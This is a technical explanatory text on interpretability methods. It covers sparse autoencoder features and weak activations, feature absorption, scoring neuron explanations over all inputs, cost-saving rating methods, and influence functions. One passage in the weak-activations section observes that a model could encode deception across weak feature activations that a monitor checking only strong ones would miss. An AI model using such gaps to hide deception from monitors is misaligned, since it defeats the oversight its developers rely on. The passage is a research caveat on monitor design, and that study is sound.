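TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token, so its cutoff varies from token to token. Suppose $k = 3$, and the activations on one token are 9, 6, 4 and 2, while those on another are 2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. TopK removes the 2 from the first token but keeps the 0.5 on the second. A feature can therefore still have weak activations on tokens where little else is active. Gao and colleagues say that forcing every token to use exactly $k$ features is probably not ideal.

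### Whether weak activations matter

Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations not to be especially meaningful, and aren't too concerned if they fit the label badly. Their argument starts from how an SAE rebuilds the model's internal state $x$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. A feature with a tenth of the activation adds a tenth as much to the state. In a one-layer model, its effect on the output also shrinks roughly in proportion. Anthropic's 2023 study acknowledges that there is no watertight version of this argument for deeper models, where later layers can amplify a small difference.

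Experiments suggest that weak activations can be removed with little loss in reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues saw that rounding small activations to zero could make features more specific without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. TopK SAEs, which discard many weak activations by design, reconstruct the state better than standard SAEs with the same number of active features. One score in an evaluation from the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, also gives weak activations less weight, because it weights each example by the feature's activation as a share of its maximum.

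Reconstruction error, however, somewhat understates the effect of removing weak activations, because it squares each mistake. Removing a feature at a tenth of its maximum activation takes away a tenth of its maximum contribution, but adds only a hundredth of the squared error that removing it at its maximum would add. The success of TopK SAEs also doesn't show that the weak activations of a standard SAE were noise, because a TopK SAE learns a new set of features and may store the same information in them.

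Weak activations can also outweigh strong ones if there are enough of them. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one token in a million, all about a bridge, and 0.5 on one token in 1,000, all about something else. The weak activations then make up 98% of the feature's total activation. Weighting by activation helped the label "Arabic script", but it wouldn't justify the label "bridge" here, so the weighted share has to be checked for each feature.

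Many features can each have a small effect on the same output. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs had, on average, fewer than 300 active features per token. If 250 weak features each changed some output by 0.02 in the same direction, the total change would be 5. If their directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.3. How much weak activations matter together depends largely on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

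The strongest reason not to ignore them concerns *circuits*, which are accounts of how features affect one another. Suppose a feature's activation is

$$f = g + 0.2\,p,$$

where $g$ measures how much the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge and $p$ measures how positive it is, both from 0 to 10. The top examples will all be about the bridge. An enthusiastic restaurant review has $g = 0$ and $p = 10$, so its activation is 2. If a later part of the model uses this feature to predict praise, a researcher who trusts the label will see an inexplicable connection between bridges and restaurants. She understands the feature when it is strongly active but not when it is doing this job.

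By the same argument, a model could represent something like deception, or an error in code, through weak activations of several features at once, and a monitor that looked only for strong activations would miss it. In a related experiment, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on misspelled variable names, division by zero and other errors in code, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they forced the feature to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

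A single feature therefore seems to strongly affect how the model handles errors, which counts against the idea that this information is scattered across weak activations. But setting the feature to a large negative value does more than switch it off, and might also cancel other features' contributions. The experiment covers one feature, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that many others represent different kinds of errors.

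Moderate activations can improve a model's predictions. In the 2023 study, removing the Arabic feature made the one-layer model worse at predicting Arabic text where the feature was very active, and also, to a lesser extent, where it was about half as active. But half strength is much stronger than barely active, and some of the disagreement probably comes from different ideas of what counts as weak.

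A simple compromise would be to treat a feature as active only above, say, half its maximum. This would hide most of the confusing examples, but it would also leave some tokens with no active features, which would have to be explained some other way. Ignoring the weakest activations seems reasonable for someone who wants a short label and has checked that they make up little of the feature's total activation, but it is much riskier when tracing a circuit or building a detector.

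### Relevant text that gets no response

Looking at every activation band still leaves out the texts on which a feature doesn't activate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes a feature that fired mainly on apostrophes, especially at higher activations, but did not fire on many other apostrophes. Removing the feature mainly reduced the model's prediction of "s" as the next token. The feature may therefore respond to apostrophes that are likely to be followed by "s". If so, not firing on the others is correct, and the label "apostrophes" is too broad.

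Templeton and colleagues checked that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but left a fuller test to later work. Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) reported such a test in the Transformer Circuits Thread. For each of the four labels, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of text and rate the label's relevance from 0 to 10. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the sample to test. The other three features didn't fire on most snippets containing their concept, even when it was highly relevant.

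For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage rated 10 about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from regrowing, and the tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat. These three were among the 10% of the SAE's features that fired most often on snippets about their concepts, but they were far from the best. Another feature, which responded to the history of tourist attractions, fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 for that concept.

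These results undermine the labels, but they don't show that the features are incoherent. The top examples that Templeton and colleagues printed for the brain sciences feature mostly showed people recommending neuroscience books or asking whether to study the subject. "Conversations about learning neuroscience" might have been a better label, and it would not have predicted that the feature would respond to a technical passage on nerve fibres. Turner and colleagues also found other features that fired where the original one didn't, including one that tended to fire on text very close to the word "brain". They suggest that a group of features may together represent a broad topic, though they couldn't account for all the relevant snippets this way.

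The 2023 study had already found a small group of this kind. The main Arabic feature did not fire on a common prefix equivalent to "the", and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer split one Arabic character into two tokens, the main feature fired only on the second and another feature fired on the first.

### Testing a feature against its own examples

A feature can fail to activate on text that fits its label because the label is too broad or because the feature responds to only some of the text it should. Tian and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by leaving the label out of their sensitivity test and giving the language model only the feature's activating examples to imitate. When they added an automatically generated description to the prompt, the imitations were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions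 were too general.

The annotators who judged the imitations also rated control texts accurately. They placed 96% of the genuine activating texts in the top two of four similarity categories, and all of the texts written for unrelated features in the bottom two. Of the 62 imitations that failed to activate their feature, they judged only one unrelated to the examples. The imitations weren't copies of the examples. They shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two real examples of the same feature.

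Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. These figures are much higher than one would expect from the results of Turner and colleagues, although the two studies used different models, SAEs and features. The difference makes sense if features fail to activate mostly because their labels are too broad, since text that closely resembles the examples is a much easier test than text that merely fits the label. For the typical feature that Tian and colleagues could test, the problem seems to be an incomplete description.

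The remaining failures are harder to blame on the label, since the test didn't use one. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the standard interpretability score (0.24) and almost not at all with how often a feature fired (−0.06), so neither the score nor the firing rate is much use for predicting these failures.

Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity across all seven designs that Tian and colleagues tested. The comparison is imperfect because their filters removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% from the million-feature ones, so the averages describe only the features that remained. The trend held when they controlled for how often features fired. At a given size, SAEs with more features active at once were more sensitive. Making an SAE sparser might therefore remove confusing weak activations but also make features miss more of the text they should fire on.

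### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified one cause of these gaps, which they call *feature absorption*. A general feature can stop firing on cases that a more specific feature already covers, because SAE training rewards having few active features.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction $p$, and everything else about the word "short" as a direction $c$. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. The state for "short" is $p + c$. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

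- One feature for $p$ and another for $c$ both fire with an activation of 1, for a total of 2.
- A single feature with the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ fires with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

The reconstruction is perfect whether one feature fires or two, but a standard SAE's training loss penalises the sum of activations, so the loss is lower with one. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the first-letter information, and an "S" feature that fires on other S words but not on "short".

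Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature, present 5% of the time, appeared only alongside another, present 25% of the time. The SAE's version of the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have covered.

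The "short" example comes from a real SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. One of its features appeared to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such tokens, but on "short" a feature for that word fired instead. Chanin and colleagues switched features off one at a time and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", the effect was no longer significant. The model was getting the first letter from a feature whose examples gave no reason to think it was about spelling.

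To look for more cases, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to recognise each first letter. They counted a case as absorption when the classifier was right, the letter's main features were inactive, and a single other feature with some of the letter's direction had a dominant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs, which fits the trend Tian and colleagues found. A larger SAE has room for more specific features, and each can activate in place of a general feature in some cases.

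The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the main feature still fires weakly. First letters are also unusually easy to check, since everyone agrees on the right answer. A feature that tracks bias or deception is harder to check, and Chanin and colleagues warn that it could have similar gaps.

A penalty on active features can also favour the opposite arrangement, in which specific concepts merge into a general feature. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, also calls this absorption, and works out when it is cheaper. Suppose $k$ related concepts such as apple, banana and pear are present together, each differs from their shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, and every active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features cost $\lambda k$. A single "fruit" feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$,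 so it is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ with two concepts and about $1.1\alpha^2$ with ten. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, Zhang found that families of related words followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on held-out families. A merged feature would have a broad but accurate label, but its top examples might suggest too narrow a label if they were all about apples.

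Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as an interpretability illusion. The "S" feature still responds to words that start with S, so it isn't polysemantic, but its description is incomplete. An accurate description would be something like "starts with S, except for 'short' and various other words", which no natural label captures. The "short" feature is misleading because its direction combines the word with its first letter. Every example of "short" starts with S, so no sample of activating texts from any part of the range could reveal the combination. Chanin and colleagues found it only by comparing the feature's direction with the classifier's and changing the model's internal state.

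## Rating explanations on all inputs instead of the strongest

A label such as "starts with S" can fit every example on which a feature fires and still be wrong, because it can also fit inputs on which the feature doesn't fire. Human raters usually see only the strongest examples, so their ratings measure only recall and can't reveal this error. Oikarinen and colleagues explain this limitation by putting the evaluation methods of 19 studies into one notation.

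For each input $i$ in a dataset, let $a_i$ be 1 if the unit is strongly active and 0 if it isn't, and let $c_i$ be 1 if raters think the explanation fits and 0 if they don't. Raters who see only strongly activating inputs produce the score

$$s = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i a_i},$$

which is recall on those inputs. Every input with $a_i = 0$ drops out of both sums. An explanation can therefore expand to cover any number of inactive inputs without losing a point, and "a picture" would get a perfect score for every unit in an image model. (Some papers call this score precision, because they treat the unit as a detector for the concept.)

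### A dog unit with the label "animal"

In an invented set of 10,000 images, 1,000 show animals, 100 of those show dogs, and 25 of the dogs are poodles. A unit has an activation of 1 on every dog image and 0 on all others. *Overlap* is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. The last column gives the correlation on a top-and-random sample of 25 dogs and 25 random images, two of which show other animals.

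| Label | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Overlap | Correlation, all images | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 100% | 10% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| "poodle" | 25% | 100% | 99% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

As with the unit that fired on pets, recall doesn't reveal that a label is too broad, nor precision that one is too narrow. Accuracy is high for all three labels because most images neither show an animal nor activate the unit. The correlation over all images is clearly highest for the right label, but on the top-and-random sample the correlation for "animal" is nearly perfect.

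### Which scores notice a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests around these mistakes. In the *missing labels* test, they take a concept that describes a unit well and delete half of its labels at random, which imitates too narrow an explanation. In the *extra labels* test, they add as many false labels as there are true ones, which imitates too broad an explanation. A usable score should drop in both cases. They required a drop of at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. The units came from eight settings in image and language models, plus simulated units that matched a concept exactly and were active on between one in 10,000 and half of all inputs.

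Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall never dropped when they added false labels. Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI reported for fuzzing, dropped for only 54% of the real units. The trouble is rarity. If a perfectly labelled unit is active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the label's coverage lowers balanced accuracy by

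$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

That is 5.6 percentage points for a unit active on 10% of inputs, but only 0.005 points for a unit active on one input in 10,000, as SAE features often are.

Correlation failed the extra labels test when half of the sample came from the top activations, because it dropped for only 60% of real units. This is probably why Huang and colleagues found poor precision and recall among explanations with simulation scores above 0.8.

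Tests that generate new inputs tend to err the other way. Someone who generates pictures of dogs and compares them with a dataset usually counts every dataset image as a non-dog, although some show dogs. The scores that still work despite these missing labels can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combining the two, as Huang and colleagues did.

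Real labeling mistakes tend to involve related concepts, so a bad label for a dog unit is more likely to include wolves than unrelated objects. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with the next broader category in a dictionary of word meanings, and the random deletions with a real subcategory, the same five scores passed. Balanced accuracy still failed, although it detected the broader category for 65% of neurons, up from none.

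A score can pass these tests and still be unreliable, though. Cosine similarity passed, but adding 1 to every activation in one set of units reduced its ability to pick out correct explanations from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. Adding 1 doesn't change what the units respond to. On units with known meanings, correlation did best on the same measure, averaging 0.88 against 0.67 for recall. Precision, which failed, averaged 0.80, nearly the same as F1 and overlap, which passed and averaged 0.81. So the tests give a strong reason not to rely on recall alone, but much less help in choosing among the other scores.

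### Choosing which images to label

Computing a correlation over a whole dataset requires someone to check every image for the concept. At $0.004 per judgment and three raters per image, checking 50,000 images costs $600 for one explanation of one neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, looked for a way to estimate the correlation from far fewer judgments.

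A uniform random sample wastes most of them. If 100 of 10,000 images show the concept, a sample of 50 contains none of them with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

In those cases, every label in the sample is 0, so the correlation can't be computed. An ImageNet class makes up one image in 1,000 on average, so a sample of 50 would include none of its images about 95% of the time.

*Importance sampling* draws promising images more often and then corrects for having done so. From here on, let $a_i$ be the unit's actual activation on image $i$. Write $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ for the activation and the concept label after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The correlation over $N$ images is then a plain average:

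$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad h_i = \bar a_i\,\bar c_i.$$

Suppose a researcher draws image $i$ with probability $q_i$ instead of $1/N$, and multiplies its contribution by the weight $w_i = \frac{1/N}{q_i}$. The expected value of one weighted draw is

$$\sum_i q_i \cdot \frac{1/N}{q_i}\, h_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i = \rho.$$

The $q_i$ cancel, so the estimate is right on average for any sampling rule that gives every relevant image some chance.

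The choice of rule matters for how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. The variance of a weighted draw is its mean square minus $\rho^2$, and only the mean square depends on the rule. A mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean absolute value:

$$\sum_i q_i \left(\frac{h_i}{N q_i}\right)^2 \;\ge\; \left(\sum_i q_i\,\frac{|h_i|}{N q_i}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |h_i|\right)^2.$$

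The right-hand side doesn't contain $q_i$, so no rule can do better than reach it. The two sides are equal when $|h_i|/q_i$ is the same for every image, so the best rule is

$$q_i \propto |\bar a_i\, \bar c_i|.$$

If a concept is in 1% of images, this makes an image with the concept 99 times as likely to appear as an image without it that has the same activation.

The rule needs the labels $c_i$, which the study is meant to collect. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore substitute guesses from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. Running it over the whole dataset takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. They also add a small constant so that no image has zero chance of being sampled, and they estimate the mean and standard deviation of the labels from the same weighted sample.

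A cruder rule makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the model flags 200 of the 10,000 images, including 90 of the 100 that show the concept. Half the draws come from the flagged images and half from the rest, so a flagged image has a weight of 0.04 and an unflagged one a weight of 1.96. About 11 of 50 draws will show the concept. Without weights, the concept would seem to be in 22% or 23% of all images, but the weights bring the expected estimate back to the true 1%.

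The risk in the same example comes from images the model missed, each of which counts 49 times as much as a flagged one. The sample has about a 2.5% chance of including one of the ten missed images, which would raise the estimated frequency of the concept from about 0.9% to 4.8%. The revised paper, *Beyond Top Activations*, limits this effect by drawing 20% of the images uniformly. Every image then has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed 5.

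### Raters who make mistakes

Even a low error rate among raters is too high when the concept is rare. Suppose each rater is wrong 13% of the time, the rate Oikarinen and colleagues first measured on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. A rater who checks 10,000 images, 100 of which show dogs, will correctly mark about 87 dogs and wrongly mark about 1,287 other images as dogs. A unit that fires on exactly the 100 dogs would correlate at only 0.21 with the rater's "dog" labels.

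Taking a majority vote helps, but it ignores how unlikely the concept was to begin with. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the probability of the concept before anyone has looked, $\eta$ is the error rate, and $y$ raters say yes while $n$ say no, the odds that the concept is present are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}.$$

With $\pi = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.13$, two yes votes give a probability of 31%, which a majority vote would have treated as certain. If SigLIP's starting probability had been 50%, the same two votes would give 98%.

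The formula assumes that raters err independently and at the same rate on every image, but a confusing image will probably fool several people at once. *Beyond Top Activations* tried letting the error rate vary between images. The results were slightly worse, perhaps because even nine ratings per image are too few to estimate that rate.

### How much the method saves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the procedure in two ways on neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50. In one test, they simulated raters by taking ImageNet's own labels and flipping 13% of them at random to imitate human error. In the other, nine Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 300 images for each of five neurons. The researchers chose these neurons because their concepts, such as "lizard", were unambiguous. In both tests, they compared the estimated correlation with the one computed from ImageNet's labels for the whole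 dataset.

Guided sampling reached the same error as uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer labels. Bayesian aggregation cut the number of ratings by about another factor of five, for a total reduction of about 150 times. Evaluating 1,000 explanations would cost an estimated $720 instead of $108,000. But most of the fivefold reduction seems to come from SigLIP, because Bayes' rule did only about as well as a majority vote when every image had the same starting probability.

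These figures changed in a larger test. *Beyond Top Activations* used ten neurons with 600 images each, and the error rate was 23%. Sampling now cut the cost about 13-fold and aggregation cut it threefold, for a combined saving of roughly 40-fold, from about $90,000 to $2,160. A workshop poster by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues had put the total at about 60-fold. A 40-fold saving still makes such a study practical, but five clear neurons were evidently too few to measure the saving.

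Validating the method on ten clear neurons may also make it look better than it is. In *Beyond Top Activations*, raters' agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.40 for these neurons but only 0.27 and 0.19 for the two models in the main study, where the explanations were whatever the automatic methods had produced. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated the validation concepts themselves. Even on the validation neurons, the budget used in the main study left an expected error of about 20%, so a true correlation of 0.20 might be measured as 0.16 or 0.24.

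How much work guided sampling saves also depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The researchers grouped 2,048 neurons by this measure. For about half of them, SigLIP was nearly perfect, and guided sampling cut the average error from 68% to 9%. For the 217 neurons whose concepts it could barely detect, the error was 27% with either method. SigLIP's bad guesses therefore did no harm on average, but they saved almost no work, and human raters are most needed for the concepts it can't recognise.

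Where SigLIP recognises the concept, human ratings may not be worth paying for. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation, or as 100 ratings combined with its predictions. Human ratings alone were more accurate only above about 1,000 per explanation. The main study combined 540 ratings per explanation with SigLIP's predictions, and using SigLIP alone would have increased the error by only about 15%.

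### Which explanations did best

The main study covered 100 random neurons in each of two image models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Five methods each produced one explanation per neuron. Linear Explanations fits a neuron's activations across the whole dataset, using only one concept in this study. CLIP-Dissect matches activations to concepts using CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP. INVERT chooses the class label that best separates the neuron's high activations from its low ones. Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to summarise the top images, and MAIA is the agent that runs its own experiments.

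The table gives the average correlation for the two models, calculated from the results in *Beyond Top Activations*. In the last column, every image has the same starting probability, so SigLIP affects only the choice of images.

| Method | SigLIP guesses as starting probabilities | Same starting probability for all images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 |
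| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations came first in both columns and under a majority vote. The researchers think this is because it was the only method optimised for the full range of activations, while the two methods based on language models relied mainly on top images and produced explanations that were too specific. This fits what Paulo and colleagues found for text, but other differences between the methods could explain much of the result.

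The winning version of Linear Explanations learns its concepts from SigLIP's labels, and the study also used SigLIP to choose the images and set the starting probabilities. With equal starting probabilities, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant in either model (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). In an automatic comparison, also scored with SigLIP, the version that learned from ImageNet's class labels instead of SigLIP's scored 0.179 on ResNet-50, slightly below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, but was well ahead of both on ViT-B-16.

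INVERT also doesn't fit the researchers' explanation well. It picks the label for which a random image with the label is most likely to activate the neuron more than a random image without it. This criterion uses images from the whole activation range, though it ignores how large the differences in activation are, and INVERT still came only third. Members of the same research group also developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. That could bias the choice of test towards what their methods optimise, but it would not explain why Describe-and-Dissect did so badly.

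The language-model methods may have been at a disadvantage for other reasons. Describe-and-Dissect ran on a small Llama model, and MAIA sometimes returned answers such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could look for in an image. The researchers expect both methods to do better on SAE features, whose top examples should be more representative.

Even the best average correlation was only about 0.2, and a label with that correlation accounts for 4% of the variance in a neuron's activation. Rater error lowers the measured correlation, so the explanations are probably somewhat better than that. Some neurons in ViT-B-16 scored above 0.5, including one that seemed to respond only to ibex and mountain goats. No neuron in ResNet-50 scored very high. One responded to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could have described it well.

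### Explanations with more than one part

A neuron that activates on both trains and invertebrates needs an explanation with at least two parts. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical formulas, such as "cat OR dog", that approximate when a neuron is active. A formula can include several unrelated concepts, but it doesn't rank them by how strongly they activate the neuron. The search also counted a neuron as active only at its highest activations, so the formula would miss a concept that produced only moderate ones.

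Oikarinen and Weng used a weighted sum instead in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024). The explanation "3 × dog + 2 × cat" predicts an activation of 3 for a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for an image with both. In general, the prediction for image $i$ is

$$\hat a_i = \sum_j w_j\, c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the presence of concept $j$ in the image and $w_j$ is its weight. Such a sum could also describe the Golden Gate Bridge feature from Claude 3 Sonnet, with a large weight for the bridge and smaller ones for other bridges and monuments.

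*Beyond Top Activations* reports that, with SigLIP scoring the explanations, full weighted sums of concepts reached average correlations of 0.38 on ResNet-50 and 0.35 on ViT-B-16, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for a single concept. ResNet-50 neurons needed 4.7 concepts on average and ViT-B-16 neurons only 1.8, which fits the impression that ResNet-50's neurons are more polysemantic. A weighted sum assumes that each concept always adds the same amount, so it can't express "birds, but only in flight" unless that is defined as a separate concept.

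In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) kept the logical formulas but wrote a separate one for each band of activations. A clustering algorithm divides the neuron's range into five bands, and a search finds the formula that best overlaps with the image regions in each band. If the formula is "train" for the strongest band and "insect OR crab" for a middle band, the reader can see the second meaning that the top images left out.

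Finding those regions originally required datasets in which people had outlined every object, so a neuron that responded to something nobody had outlined would get a wrong or vague formula. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced the human outlines with a model that finds any concept the user types in. On 512 neurons of an image model trained to recognise places, the new formulas had about the same overlap as those from human outlines, with 0.21 against 0.22 in the weakest band and 0.08 against 0.07 in the strongest.

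Overlap depends heavily on the size of the regions compared, so overlap scores alone don't show that weak activations are easier to explain than strong ones. If a band and an unrelated concept each cover 30% of all pixels, their overlap by chance will be 0.18, but if each covers 1%, it will be only 0.005. The weakest band probably covers far more of each image than the strongest, so a fair comparison would need a random baseline for each band.

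In the automatic comparison in *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2023 method, with up to 15 concepts per neuron, scored 0.15 on ResNet-50 and 0.06 on ViT-B-16. A single formula for the top activations scored almost as well (0.14 and 0.05), and one well-chosen concept scored higher. But the 2023 method used a human-labelled dataset that lacked most of the animal species these models recognise, and it was not designed for neurons like those in ViT-B-16, which give one number per image.

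The scoring also combines the five formulas into one prediction oddly, by adding up the midpoints of all the bands whose formulas fit. An image that fits the formulas for bands centred on 1, 3 and 5 gets a predicted activation of 9, although the real activation can be in only one band. The open-vocabulary version could fix the missing species, but La Rosa and Gilpin did not compare it with methods that predict activations, because they regard matching regions of an image as a different goal.

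## Training examples ranked as most influential

Researchers also rank examples to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, which a unit's label doesn't show. They give each training example an *influence score*, an estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour on one test input, and read the examples that score highest. Many of these scores come from *influence functions*, a tool from 1970s statistics that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied to modern machine learning.

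An influence function estimates how a model's loss (its error) on a test input would change if one training example had counted slightly more, or not at all. Retraining without each example in turn would measure this directly, but a dataset of 50,000 examples would need 50,000 training runs. The influence function is instead calculated using the already trained model.

Training looks for parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Suppose example $i$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum then moves by some small amount $\Delta\theta$, to a point where the gradient is zero again:

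$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\, g_i \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, so it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The parameters move further in directions where the loss is flat. The test loss changes by $g_{\text{test}}^\top \Delta\theta$, which gives the influence

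$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{test},i} = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

A positive value means that extra weight on the example would lower the test loss. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so it should raise the test loss by about $\mathcal{I}_{\text{test},i}/n$.

To explain a prediction, a researcher computes this value for every training example and shows the few with the highest values. The researcher then claims, for example, that the model called a picture a dog because of these five training pictures. The derivation is valid only if training reached a true minimum, the loss curves upwards there in every direction, and the change is small. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks usually violate the first two conditions. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to invert, so practical methods approximate it.

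### Why mislabelled examples come first

The highest scores often belong to mislabelled or unusual examples, as Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) show in *RelatIF*. Influence grows with the length of an example's gradient, and the gradient is usually long when the model fits the example badly. If $p$ is the probability that a classifier gives to an example's label, the gradient of the usual loss is

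$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

an identity that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. For a typical training picture with $p = 0.95$, the first factor is 0.05. For a mislabelled one with $p = 0.05$ it is 0.95, or 19 times as large. The second factor varies too, but the mislabelled picture starts with a large advantage.

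Training examples that a model fits poorly can rank as most influential for many different test inputs. Barshan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and found the most influential training example for each of 10,000 test digits. Only 2,704 different examples appeared in the results, and the classifier gave their labels an average probability of 17%. In another test, a network classified surnames by language. The most influential examples for its classification of "Vasyukov" as Russian included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, which are Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese.

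These lists can still be right about influence, since a badly fitted example may have changed the model a lot. Someone looking for labelling mistakes would want to see it. But it does little to explain one prediction if it also ranks as highly influential for hundreds of unrelated ones.

### Dividing by the effect on the whole model

*RelatIF* sets a limit on how much reweighting an example may change the model overall, then looks for the example that can change the test loss most within that limit. The first version limits the movement of the parameters to some small distance $\delta$. Since $\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}g_i$, the extra weight must satisfy

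$$|\epsilon| \le \frac{\delta}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i\rVert}.$$

The test loss changes by $|\epsilon\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{test},i}|$, which is largest when $\epsilon$ reaches its limit. The limit $\delta$ is the same for every example, so it drops out of the ranking and leaves the score

$$\frac{|\mathcal{I}_{\text{test},i}|}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i\rVert}.$$

The second version limits the change in the model's predictions. It uses the Fisher information matrix $F = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$ in place of $H$, where $g$ is the gradient on an example whose label comes from the model's own predicted probabilities. The loss on such an example changes by $-\epsilon\, g^\top F^{-1} g_i$, and the average square of that change is

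$$\epsilon^2\, g_i^\top F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g g^\top]\,F^{-1} g_i = \epsilon^2\, g_i^\top F^{-1} g_i = \epsilon^2\,\mathcal{I}_{i,i}.$$

If $\epsilon^2\mathcal{I}_{i,i}$ is limited to $\delta^2$, then $|\epsilon|$ is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\mathcal{I}_{i,i}}$, and the score is $|\mathcal{I}_{\text{test},i}|/\sqrt{\mathcal{I}_{i,i}}$. The divisor is the square root of the example's influence on itself.

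For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and its Hessian and Fisher matrix are both the identity matrix. Influence is then the dot product of the training and test gradients, and both versions divide this product by the length of the training gradient. That length is $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.49$ for the outlier below and $\sqrt{1.04} \approx 1.02$ for the typical example.

| Training example | Influence, test gradient (1, 0) | Relative influence | Influence, test gradient (0, 1) | Relative influence |
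|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, gradient (3, 9) | 3 | 0.32 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Typical example, gradient (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The outlier ranks first by influence for both test inputs, but it ranks first by relative influence only for the second, where its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the test gradient.

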